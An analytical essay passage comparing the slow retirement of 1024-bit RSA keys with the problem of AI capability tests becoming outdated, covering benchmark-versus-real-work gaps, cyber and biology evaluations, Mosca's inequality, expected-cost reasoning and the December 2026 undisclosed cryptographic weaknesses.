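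The two studies used different projects, tasks and standards, so the drop from total rejection to one half does not show that the gap narrowed. Within the later study, maintainers' acceptance seemed to rise nearly ten percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. METR treated this as tentative. If it is right, the gap grew even as models improved on both measures, and the test score would have increasingly overstated how much of the models' work maintainers would accept.

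The later comparison was also unfair to the models because the agents got one attempt, whereas a human contributor reads the maintainer's comments and sends a corrected version. METR therefore did not present the gap as a fixed limit on what the models could do. The agents it studied dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do much better, particularly if someone tells them what maintainers look for.

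### Paid freelance work

The *Remote Labor Index* uses real work more than most benchmarks do. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past projects from freelancers, along with the original instructions and the finished work. The 240 projects range from architecture and product design to video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

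Three human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work they paid for. The AI succeeds if a majority consider its work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed scoring guides, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

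In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. It would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so its successes were mostly on cheaper jobs. Many of the failures were basic. Nearly 18% of the AI submissions contained corrupt or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video for a client who asked for eight minutes.

AI agents completed almost no freelance projects at a time when the best models nearly matched people on narrower tests of professional work. The paper cites one such test, a benchmark by Patwardhan and colleagues that covers tasks common to many occupations, such as writing and web research. A company that had read only that benchmark result might have expected agents to complete a large share of freelance projects.

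Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% in the same table, so leading models still differed by a factor of two. The original 2.5% was therefore poor evidence that real work would stay out of reach.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked evaluators which of two AI submissions came closer to completing the project, and converted the answers into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. Newer models generally scored higher, even when nearly every project was still failing. Unlike the success rate, the scores could detect improvement in work that a client would still have rejected.

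The Index is also easier than real work in some ways. Each project comes with complete instructions and files, and there is no client to question or satisfy. It leaves out jobs that involve teamwork or whose results take time to judge. Evaluators spent about 11 minutes on each submission in the original study, whereas a client may discover a fault after weeks of use. A score of 41.3% is much closer to a measure of real work than a multiple-choice score is, but it doesn't mean that an agent could replace two freelancers in five.

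### Why one field's delay says little about another's

The four cases do not support a standard allowance, such as a year, between success on a test and success on the real task. Experts' mistakes did not even run in the same direction. For the biology trial, surveyed specialists and skilled forecasters predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, overestimating both rates and the difference between them. With Zero Energy, AISI underestimated the models, which solved the test on their first try although AISI had expected it to last.

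Part of the reason is that something different was missing in each case. In a cyber range, the model does the whole task itself and finds out within seconds or minutes whether a step has worked. In the biology trial, a beginner had to carry out the model's advice, and better advice doesn't make cells grow faster. Better models could help with some of this, but training, time and physical skill would still matter. In open-source software, the model's code often didn't meet other people's standards, which a model can follow more easily once it knows them.

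Zero Energy measures what a model can do alone, so its absolute success rate matters. The biology trial measures uplift, the difference a model makes to a person's chances, so a rule-out claim depends on comparing people who have the model with people who don't. If novices become better at laboratory work for some other reason, their success rate with AI will rise without any increase in uplift.

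The figures also don't allow a comparison of how fast AI improved in each field. The freelance score rose by almost 39 percentage points in 13 months. In cyber security, results went from three successes in ten attempts on a weak network to twelve in twelve on a hardened one in about seven months, but nobody knows how much harder the second network was. The biology trial provides only one measurement, so it can't show a rate of improvement. Evaluators have to measure the gap in their own field, and measure it again as models improve.

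### Removing the easier conditions one at a time

Cryptographers who break a version of a cipher with fewer rounds than the full one can add a round back and see whether the attack still works. Evaluators can similarly list the conditions that made an AI test easier than the real task, remove them one at a time, and record how far performance falls from the original result.

Before the new runs, testers should list the conditions to restore, including those that made the original test harder. The list should also fit the claim. Safeguards should be on it if the claim is about what an ordinary customer could do with the model, but they should stay disabled throughout if the claim is about what a thief could do with it.

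Next, the evaluators need to repeat the original test with the same model and budget. If they introduce defenders but also use a newer model with more computing time, a steady success rate could mean that defenders make no difference, or that the improvements offset their effect. Without the repeated baseline, the evaluators can't tell these explanations apart.

AISI plans to remove one of the easier conditions in Zero Energy. Thesis9 reports that the next version will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. Comparing them will show how much of the November success depended on the setup error. AISI could then add a security team, first with the foothold in place and then without it.

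The final test should remove as many simplifying conditions as possible at once, because their effects can interact. Suppose a model succeeds in nine out of ten runs when it starts outside, and in nine out of ten when defenders are present. It might still fail almost every time when it faces both, because getting in from outside takes longer and gives the defenders more chances to notice it. Tests that remove each simplifying condition separately would miss this.

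The number of runs limits how small a drop in the success rate evaluators can detect. If a model succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs under the original conditions and 9 out of 12 under the new ones, the difference could easily be chance. The second result would have to drop to 7 out of 12 to be significant at the 5% level on a standard two-sided test. More runs are affordable in this case. Another dozen would cost about $2,000 in model usage at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, whereas building the network took five months.

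In biology, by contrast, an extra condition may be simple to describe but hard to test. The trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time to compare just two groups, so researchers could not repeat it for every new model and every change in conditions. They could run smaller studies on one change at a time, such as giving novices more practice with AI or letting models respond to live video, and run the full trial only for models that make a clear difference in the smaller studies.

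Evaluators should record partial progress along with success. AISI counted steps completed on its earlier network, Hong and colleagues tracked stages of laboratory work, and the Remote Labor Index uses Elo scores. A model that fails every run after a condition is removed may have stopped at the first obstacle or just short of the goal, and its successor is more likely to succeed in the second case. When every run succeeds, time and cost can show differences that the success rate does not.

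The result is a short table for each model, with one row for every condition removed and columns for success, cost and the point at which failed runs stopped. Evaluators can fill in the same table for the next model. If adding defenders lowered the first model's success rate by 60 percentage points but lowers the next model's by only 20, the gap between the test and the real task is closing. The original score could not have shown this change because it was already at 100%.

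Some conditions can't be removed, because nobody should let a model attack an unsuspecting company or ask novices to make a dangerous virus. Evaluators have to use simulated networks and harmless substitutes instead. They should keep those rows in the table and mark them as unmeasured. An unmeasured row isn't evidence that the model would fail there, so a developer who relies on that condition for a rule-out claim needs some other reason to believe the model would fail.

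## Deciding whether to retire now, wait or keep to a set date

Evaluators rarely have time to fill in every row of such a table. A developer may release its next model while they are still testing the current one against a security team, and somebody has to decide whether the old test or threshold is good enough in the meantime. People responsible for key lengths have faced the same choice since 2007. Some wanted to act before the evidence was complete, and some wanted to wait for results on ordinary moduli. Others prefer to set a date in advance and give little weight to individual results.

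### Acting before the evidence is complete

The main argument for starting early is that replacement is slow. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, gives the example of DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures that protects the internet's address book. The US government told its agencies to adopt it by December 2009 and set a deadline for submitting their plans. The agencies already had guidance and a pilot to practise on, but in 2026 NIST's scans were still finding federal domains without signatures. Hurst, who has worked on such changes, expects that by the time everyone agrees an attack is practical, they will wish they had started years earlier.

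Some delays do permanent damage. An eavesdropper who records encrypted traffic today keeps the copy, even if both ends of the connection upgrade their encryption next year. A device bought today may run for twenty years, and changing how it checks its own software may require replacing the circuit board. Similarly, an AI developer can add safeguards at any time to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model once somebody has published or stolen the weights, the numbers the model learned in training.

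In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. These protections make a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing them when its most recent model did not require them, because it thought the next ones might. Anthropic released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the ordinary protections, so the precaution covered only the model most likely to need it.

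The company called this a "precautionary and provisional action". A commenter on a critical forum post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, quoted the phrase and was unsure how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one the company treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same, but a company that has not made a formal finding can still lift them if later tests are reassuring. It can also put off the finding indefinitely, so it is fair to ask for a date by which it will decide.

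OpenAI has taken similar steps. In July 2025 it gave ChatGPT agent a "High" rating for biological risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for cyber security with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Anthropic went further in November 2026 when it stated that it had met its automated R&D threshold, because it based that statement on expected progress and not on doubts about an existing model.

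Acting early has sometimes looked right afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that at the start of September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber capabilities at first. AISI's results on Zero Energy, which support that rating, came out three months later. If OpenAI had waited for this outside confirmation, it would have had to hold the model back for three months or release it without the extra limits.

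### Waiting for evidence on the general problem

In 2009 NIST wanted users to stop relying on 1024-bit RSA by the end of 2010. Bos and colleagues, two of whom (Lenstra and Kleinjung) had signed the 2007 warning, agreed that longer keys were a very good idea. But they expected the change to be "a logistical nightmare" and warned that it could lead to serious security breaches unrelated to key length. They advised users to take enough time to do it properly. Nobody needed to revoke certificates that would expire by 2014.

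Their confidence came from the 768-bit factorisation then under way, which was evidence on the general problem. That effort was already stretching the resources of people who factor numbers in the open. They thought it "virtually inconceivable" that anyone could manage an effort a thousand times larger within five years, and they were right. Waiting two years had given them a better estimate and did little harm, because plans to replace the keys were already under way.

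Bos and colleagues also discussed a published design for special factoring hardware. The estimated cost of sieving for a 1024-bit modulus was about $10 million for a year's work, after $20 million of development, and the figures for the matrix step were similar. They read these figures as the minimum cost of breaking a key, and found it reassuring that an attack would take such large resources even under very favourable assumptions about the design.

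This argument depends on who the attacker is. Bos and colleagues considered a key responsible to use if an open academic effort was unlikely to break it, and conceded that a determined, large-scale attacker could already do so. In 2010 a contributor to the mailing-list thread *2048-bit RSA keys* argued that secret agencies had probably built factoring hardware at least as good as the public designs. The contributor added that some agencies work with organised crime, so an attacker might break a key just to steal a large amount of money. Nobody outside those agencies can check these claims. The forecast covered only public efforts, and for those it has held up.

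*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) similarly argued that a model's danger should be measured by its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to what people can already do with search engines and other tools. The paper concluded that the research of the time was insufficient to establish that risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues provides the kind of evidence needed to assess marginal risk, and it found no clear benefit to novices from models that beat experts on a written test. A company that had imposed strict limits because of the written test alone might have restricted many useful answers for little gain in safety.

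Waiting works less well for AI than it did for factoring. A 1024-bit modulus was exactly as hard to factor in 2009 as in 2007, so two years of measurement improved the estimate of a fixed quantity. The laboratory trial took so long that newer models had replaced the ones it tested before the paper appeared. A model OpenAI released in July failed every run on Zero Energy, and one it announced at the start of September succeeded in every completed run. An evaluator waiting for a first success on a hardened network would have had almost no warning.

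### Keeping to a set date

People who work to fixed dates expect bad news and have already allowed for it. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's work on post-quantum cryptography, told CyberScoop that NIST had removed at least one algorithm at the end of every evaluation round because of newly discovered flaws (*NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, 2026). Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum computers. If a standards body rewrote its timetable each time a flaw appeared, manufacturers could not plan their products around it. A date also lets people act together when they disagree about the evidence, because a buyer can put it in a contract without first winning an argument about mathematics.

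The current dates cover far more than 1024-bit keys. NIST set out its approach in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the NIST document deprecates RSA at every approved key size after 2030, along with elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), a presidential order of June 2026 requires the most important systems to adopt new methods for agreeing on keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031. Agencies have until 2035 to finish the rest.

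Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has kept to its dates under some pressure. On 2 December 2026, after Anthropic published research on the new standards, the NCSC told organisations to continue on the existing timelines (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). A day later it confirmed a separate discovery affecting algorithms already in use, but did not change the timetable. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, described the discovery as new and valid, but said of the dates, "These aren't optional" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

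A single retirement date can suit one standard but not another. NIST's plan for 2010 covered everything rated at 80 bits of strength, so users who followed it had to replace both 1024-bit RSA and 160-bit elliptic-curve keys. Bos and colleagues calculated that the elliptic-curve keys were at least a thousand times harder to break, with 86 or 87 bits of strength compared with about 76 for RSA. They saw no reason to worry about the elliptic-curve keys for another decade.

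Standards bodies that set dates also change them when the evidence is strong enough. In December 2026 NIST said it was planning a "more aggressive" timeline for retiring the older algorithms, because AI had made it urgent to reconsider how long they would last. Others want NIST to go slowly. A contributor to its mailing-list thread *Deprecation timeline for quantum-vulnerable cryptography* asked it to consider the "huge" cost of replacing hardware already in use. So even a standards body that prefers fixed dates needs a rule for when to move them.

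Setting a retirement date several years ahead would be almost meaningless for an AI test. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months until the end of 2030, it would grow about 4,000-fold. A fixed date would have to be only a few months ahead, and the test would stop counting after that date unless somebody had shown that it was still hard enough. Anthropic similarly publishes a risk report every three to six months, but this schedule sets when the company reviews the evidence, not which tests it may still use.

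### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a rule for organisations preparing for quantum computers, which also works for other kinds of break. Let x be how long the information needs protection, y the replacement time, and z the time until somebody can break the current standard. An organisation should start replacing the standard now if:

x + y > z

The organisation will keep sending messages under the old standard until it finishes the replacement, y years from now. The last of those messages then has to stay secret for another x years. If somebody breaks the old standard before those x years end, they will be able to read that message while it still has to be secret.

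Suppose that in 2007 it would have taken five years to replace 1024-bit RSA keys. Lenstra estimated in an interview that somebody would factor an ordinary modulus of that length in five to ten years.

The AI rows in the table use months, and all the figures for x are assumptions.

| Case | x | y | x + y | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA in 2007, certificate trusted for a year, early break | 1 year | 5 years | 6 years | 5 years | Start now |
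| The same certificate, late break | 1 year | 5 years | 6 years | 10 years | Can wait 4 years |
| RSA in 2007, secret that must last 20 years | 20 years | 5 years | 25 years | 5 to 10 years | Start now |
| AI cyber test, steady progress | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months | 12 months | Can wait 4 months |
| AI cyber test, sudden jump | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months | 2 months | Start now |

For the one-year certificate, the answer depends on the date of the first factorisation, which is what people knew least about. But the owner only has to judge whether it could plausibly come within six years, not forecast the exact year. For the twenty-year secret, the forecast hardly matters. Messages sent in 2012, at the end of the replacement, would have to stay secret until 2032, so even the nineteen years without a public break do not yet show that waiting would have been safe.

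For an AI test, the "break" is the point at which the test can no longer support a rule-out claim. The three months in the table are the time until the developer's next risk report, and the five months are the time AISI needed to build Zero Energy. The 12 months is roughly how long a test with tasks up to eight times as long as the current time horizon would last if cyber skills kept pace with METR's trend. But models that OpenAI announced no more than about two months apart went from no successes on Zero Energy to success in every completed run. At that speed, evaluators would have to start on the next test before they had finished the current one.

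If a developer publishes a model's weights, x has no obvious limit, because people can keep running the model and improving the tools around it. The inequality then holds for any z, so before release the developer needs a test that allows for future tools.

The replacement time is also easy to underestimate. Browsers rely on root keys to vouch for websites' own keys. Hurst points out that a browser that trusts a new root key is still exposed if it also trusts an old one that an attacker can forge. So y lasts until people stop accepting the old standard, even if the new one is available earlier. Likewise, a harder AI test adds little protection while a company can still cite the easier one to support a release.

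### Comparing expected costs

Mosca's inequality leaves out how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do and what replacement costs. An expected-cost rule includes all three. Meteorologists use the same rule to decide when a forecast of bad weather justifies paying for protection. Retire the standard now if:

p × L > C

Here p is the probability that retiring now instead of later prevents a serious loss, L is the size of that loss, and C is the extra cost of acting now. The break-even probability is C/L. The figures in the following examples are invented.

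| | Root key, 2007 | AI cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Replace now or in a year | Treat as reached now or in three months |
| Loss prevented, L | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost of acting now, C | $500,000 | $20 million |
| Break-even probability | 0.05% | 2% |
| Assumed probability, p | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected loss, p × L | $1 million | $10 million |
| Result | Replace now | Wait |

The answer for the root key changes from replacing it to waiting if p falls below 0.05%. Two people who agreed about every published factorisation could still reach opposite answers. One who shared the view of Bos and colleagues and counted only open academic efforts would put p close to zero and wait. The other, who believed that secret agencies already had good factoring hardware, would put p higher and replace the key.

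The calculation should also include the risk of a hurried changeover. If rushing adds a 0.05% chance of a breach as costly as the one it is meant to prevent, that adds $500,000 to C, and the two sides are equal. Any larger risk favours waiting. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* notes that changing algorithms typically disrupts operations and stops systems from working together properly, so this risk is plausible.

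For a new key, C was often close to zero, since asking for 2048 bits usually cost no more than asking for 1024. The rule then favours the longer key at almost any probability. European advice from 2010, quoted in the *2048-bit RSA keys* thread, accepted 1024-bit moduli in existing systems but recommended at least 2432 bits for new ones.

In the AI example, a result like the one on Zero Energy might reasonably raise p from 1% to 5%. The expected loss would then be $50 million, above the $20 million cost, and the company should treat the threshold as reached. It could also look for a cheaper precaution, such as limiting only the strongest capabilities to trusted testers, as OpenAI did with Astra. That might cost $5 million, and would be worth doing even at the original 1% if it prevented more than half of the expected loss.

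Mosca's inequality and the expected-cost rule can disagree. A small shop with a 1024-bit key in 2007 might have failed Mosca's test if it expected an early break, but its expected loss was probably small because no attacker was likely to spend tens of millions of dollars on its key. Mosca's inequality is better for deciding when to start work on a replacement, which is usually cheap at first. The expected-cost rule suits the later, more expensive decision to withdraw the old standard or restrict a model.

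The expected-cost rule works badly for catastrophes. With a loss of $1 trillion and a cost of $20 million, the break-even probability is 0.002%. No AI evaluation can distinguish a probability of 0.001% from one of 0.01%, so the decision would depend on a guess. In such cases it makes more sense to agree beforehand on an observable result that will trigger action, even if the choice is partly arbitrary.

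### What false alarms cost

A company that follows the expected-cost rule will often take precautions that prove unnecessary, about 19 times in 20 if it acts whenever p is 5% and its estimates are accurate. This will look like poor judgement, even though it isn't, unless the company gives the odds when it announces each precaution. It may also be hard to tell afterwards which precautions were needed, because the record can look the same whether a safeguard prevented an attack or nobody attempted one.

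Restrictions affect people with legitimate reasons to use a model. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Cryptographers develop such attacks to find out which schemes to trust, so these safeguards could hinder their work. The statement also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both positions may be reasonable, but the companies have not explained how outside cryptographers would get access.

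Warnings can also lose credibility. In late November 2026, rumours spread for two weeks that AI had broken widely used encryption. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that some people on social media falsely claimed that RSA had been broken, although the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a "very significant" result, had said it did not concern RSA. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. One described a theoretical quantum attack that would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three supported the security of lattice schemes.

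Anthropic had shown the results to outside cryptographers before publication and stated that the findings had no practical consequences for today's systems, but it still faced a backlash from security experts. Two days later, the US government issued a warning about a different discovery to people who had just learned to discount such news. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had also told many of the same organisations that they had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A security manager with a limited budget could reasonably have struggled to tell which of these warnings required immediate spending.

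### The undisclosed weaknesses of December 2026

In its warning of 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

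On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were mathematical, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) points out that outsiders do not know whether the findings break an algorithm or only weaken the assumptions behind it.

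Experts tried to work out the rest from the NSA's guidance. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA had told operators to look for these curves but still allowed larger curves and RSA in some roles. Hurst was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already required the larger curves and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits, so the new list would have looked much the same with or without a new attack.

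Google's next step fits Valsorda's reading somewhat better. It announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser will stop accepting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, one of the 256-bit curves. But Google gave no reason. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, said the possible reasons were a new attack for ordinary computers, a more efficient one for quantum computers, or better error correction in quantum computers, and that no public information made any of these more likely than the others.

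Someone with a practical attack can often prove it without revealing the method, as Lu did by posting a factor of RSA-260. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) similarly points out that others can run the attack on a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovers keys. Smaller improvements, such as the one on reduced AES, are harder to check, and even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement. In the December case, the companies wanted to keep the algorithm secret and a public demonstration would have identified it, so the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence about how practical the attack is.

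Informed parties' changes to their own systems are more useful evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own migration from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Both companies were preparing to go public and had a financial interest in how capable their models appeared, but an expensive change to their own systems is harder to dismiss as publicity than a press statement. The NCSC's confirmation also helps, but it may not be fully independent because the NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels.

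The NCSC did not bring its own dates forward. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and said the threat would remain "the domain of national security". If that is right, the different responses make sense. An intelligence agency has to keep secrets from other states for decades, so its x and L are large. Most organisations have less to lose from the same attack, and Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic.

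Outsiders can therefore make a sensible decision without knowing which algorithm is affected. Post-quantum replacements already exist for both encryption and signatures, and organisations had to adopt them within a few years anyway because of quantum computers. C is only the cost of adopting them sooner. Hurst and Valsorda disagree about the curves but agree that organisations should adopt the replacements next, starting with the traffic that has to stay secret longest.

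Undisclosed evidence about an AI threshold is harder to act on. When Anthropic redacts the evidence on how fast AI is accelerating its research, outsiders have no agreed replacement test to adopt early, and the company wasn't already planning the possible responses, such as delaying a model or restricting who can use it. Acting has greater downsides, so the decision depends much more on the probability that the evidence supports. An outside reviewer who has seen the evidence can help most by publishing an estimate of this probability, even when the company won't allow the evidence itself to be published.

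## How 1024-bit keys were withdrawn from use

NIST announced in 2005 that it would withdraw 1024-bit RSA keys, two years before anyone factored 2^1039 − 1. But the withdrawal was slow. NIST postponed its deadline by three years, Mozilla was still removing old keys from its Firefox browser in 2015, and in 2024 Microsoft was only just planning to block the remaining ones on public websites.

### Dates set before 2007

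In May 2003 RSA Laboratories, the research arm of RSA Security, reviewed its advice on key sizes because of TWIRL, a new factoring hardware design that existed only on paper. Trei (2003), in *[Factoring] TWIRL and RSA key sizes*, forwarded a summary to a mailing list. RSA Laboratories considered the cost estimates for TWIRL inconclusive and saw no immediate effect on anyone who needed only 80 bits of strength. It still revised its recommendations because 1024-bit keys were becoming "the next horizon" for factoring researchers.

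*RSA equivalent key length/strength* (Fairbrother, 2013) quotes Wikipedia as saying that RSA Security expected 1024-bit keys to become crackable between 2006 and 2010. The company thought 2048-bit keys would be sufficient until 2030, and recommended 3072-bit keys for anything that had to stay secure after that.

NIST's 2005 guidance set a similar timetable, raising the minimum strength from 80 to 112 bits by the end of 2010. For RSA, that meant moving from 1024-bit to 2048-bit keys. *Transitions* (Barker and Roginsky, 2011), the first edition of NIST's SP 800-131A, explains the date. Academic research at the time suggested that somebody would have broken 1024-bit keys or come dangerously close by 2010, and NIST expected both computers and factoring methods to improve.

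A revised edition of NIST's guidance, dated 8 March 2007, has the same limit. Mozilla later summarised the guidance as accepting 1024-bit keys through 2010 and 2048-bit keys through 2030, and requiring at least 3072 bits after that. The computers had finished factoring 2^1039 − 1 two days before the edition's date, but the team did not announce the result until May.

### Why 2010 became 2013

By July 2009 NIST had doubts about the timetable. In its discussion paper *The Transitioning of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Sizes*, it wrote of the planned change, "We've learned that this is not so easily done." One difficulty was that the 2005 guidance had treated all digital signatures alike. While discussing the government's identity cards, NIST realised that people use signatures for different purposes, with different risks.

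NIST proposed to stop new signatures with 80-bit security on data after 2010 but to allow them for proving identity until the end of 2013, because a signature on data may have to be trusted for longer. Someone may need to check the signature on a contract years later, so a forger who breaks the key in the meantime can do damage. When an identity card signs a challenge to open a door, the reader checks the signature at once and nobody needs it again. Products that NIST had already tested could keep using such signatures to check their own software for the foreseeable future.

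The final version, from January 2011, is simpler. Barker and Roginsky set one date for all signing with these keys and use graded statuses to separate making signatures from checking them.

| Status | Meaning | 1024-bit RSA signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | No known security risk | Making and checking, through 2010 |
| Deprecated | Allowed, but the user must accept some risk | Making, 2011 to 2013 |
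| Disallowed | No longer permitted | Making, from 2014 |
| Legacy-use | Allowed only for data that somebody has already protected, possibly at some risk | Checking, from 2011, with no end date |

A "restricted" status adds conditions to a deprecated algorithm. Two-key Triple DES, an older cipher that NIST also rated at 80 bits, becomes easier to break as an attacker collects more messages encrypted under the same key. NIST let people encrypt with it until the end of 2015 if they used each key for no more than 2^20 blocks of data, which kept its effective strength at about 100 bits. RSA had no equivalent limit, because using a key less often doesn't make its modulus harder to factor.

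NIST gave two reasons for the three extra years. Some widely used protocols still required 1024-bit keys, and factoring had "not progressed as quickly as anticipated". The team that factored a 768-bit modulus in December 2009 estimated that a 1024-bit modulus would be a thousand times harder. NIST concluded from this that it would probably take another six or seven years before anyone could realistically factor one.

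NIST does not show how it reached that figure, but Lenstra and Verheul's assumptions give the same result. At their rates of improvement in hardware, methods and budgets, an attacker can solve a problem a thousand times harder after almost exactly seven years. Counting from December 2009, that gives the end of 2016. The estimate proved too pessimistic about security, since nobody had published a 1024-bit RSA factorisation ten years after that.

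The 768-bit result cannot fully explain the delay, though. Five months before the researchers finished, NIST had already proposed moving the deadline for keys used to prove identity to the end of 2013. It seems to have found first that many users could not meet the old deadline, and only then to have had evidence that waiting was fairly safe.

### What the 2007 factorisation contributed

NIST set the 2010 date for withdrawing 1024-bit keys in 2005, so the 2007 factorisation does not explain that decision, even though Lenstra's public warning came before the ban. NIST's next change was to postpone the date.

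The official documents don't mention the result either. Barker and Roginsky cite one factoring paper, the one on the 768-bit modulus, and the 2009 discussion paper relies on other standards. When Mozilla announced its own dates in 2010, it cited faster computers and NIST's recommendation. The closest thing to an acknowledgement is in a presentation by two NIST staff members, Roginsky and Vassilev (2015). They list "advances in integer factorization" among the reasons for the change, along with the breaking of DES and attacks on SHA-1. That phrase could include the 2007 work, but the same slide dates the first announcement of the plans to 2005.

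The only effect of the 2007 work on official policy that can be traced in the documents is that it contributed indirectly to a delay. The 768-bit factorisation built on that work, and NIST then used the later result to justify giving people more time.

The news in 2007 may have persuaded some companies to move early, but this is hard to confirm because companies rarely publish their reasons for choosing a key length. The news probably also made the existing plan easier to defend to a reluctant manager. The evidence doesn't show that it did more. NIST would very probably have set the same dates if the team had failed.

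### Rules for the web

NIST's standard applies to US federal agencies, but not to national security systems, and anyone else may follow it voluntarily. Even a company that followed it could not have protected its customers by itself, because of how browsers decide which websites to trust.

A website proves its identity with a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority signs the site's public key. Browsers accept the certificate if its signatures lead back to one of the authorities' root certificates. Someone who factored a single 1024-bit root key could therefore impersonate even sites that had moved to 2048-bit keys.

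In April 2010, Mozilla announced in *Dates for Phasing out MD5-based signatures and 1024-bit moduli* (Wilson, 2010) that certificate authorities would have to stop issuing 1024-bit certificates by the end of that year. Mozilla would disable or remove all 1024-bit roots at the end of 2013, but it reserved the right to act sooner if new attacks appeared.

The replies exposed several problems with the draft. Rob Stradling of the certificate authority Comodo pointed out that it banned only moduli of exactly 1024 bits, not 1023 or 1025. Rolf Lindemann noticed that an authority could issue a three-year certificate in November 2010, which would last until 2013, but not a one-year certificate in 2011, which would expire sooner. Lindemann suggested limiting the expiry date instead. Steve Roylance of GlobalSign asked for an exception at 1536 bits for customers whose smart cards could not create 2048-bit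 keys. Four days later, GlobalSign's engineers in Japan confirmed that 2048 bits would work after all.

Mozilla had changed the rule by October (*Dates for Phasing out MD5-based signatures and 1024-bit moduli*, 2010). An authority could still issue a 1024-bit certificate if the customer had a specific reason, such as a device that could not handle longer keys. But all website certificates with keys shorter than 2048 bits had to expire by the end of 2013.

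From July 2012, the *Baseline Requirements* of the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, applied the same expiry rule across the industry. Any website certificate that expired after 31 December 2013 needed a key of at least 2048 bits. However, the Forum let old 1024-bit roots stay in use. An authority could even sign new customer certificates directly with an old 1024-bit root key if the customer's application was already in use and would be very expensive to replace. The authority had to document that expense and establish that the application posed no known security risk.

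Netcraft's *certificate authorities struggle to comply with baseline requirements* reports that some certificate authorities were still issuing certificates that broke the Forum's rules more than a year after the rules took effect. Netcraft had earlier found certificates with keys that were too short. People also disagreed about whether to revoke certificates issued before July 2012. In a June 2013 message in the thread *To revoke or not to revoke 1024*, Mozilla's representative read the Forum's rules as not requiring authorities to revoke them, but pointed out that Mozilla had been warning about 1024-bit certificates since 2010.

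In the same message, Mozilla's representative postponed Mozilla's own deadline. The representative regretted having written "December 31, 2013" instead of "after December 31", and now aimed to remove the roots in the first quarter of 2014. The first removals came in September 2014. Mozilla's *Phasing out Certificates with 1024-bit RSA Keys* lists eight roots that Firefox 32 no longer trusted for websites. Mozilla's *Phase 2* (2015) confirms that Firefox 36 removed a second group, and Mozilla planned to finish in the first half of 2015.

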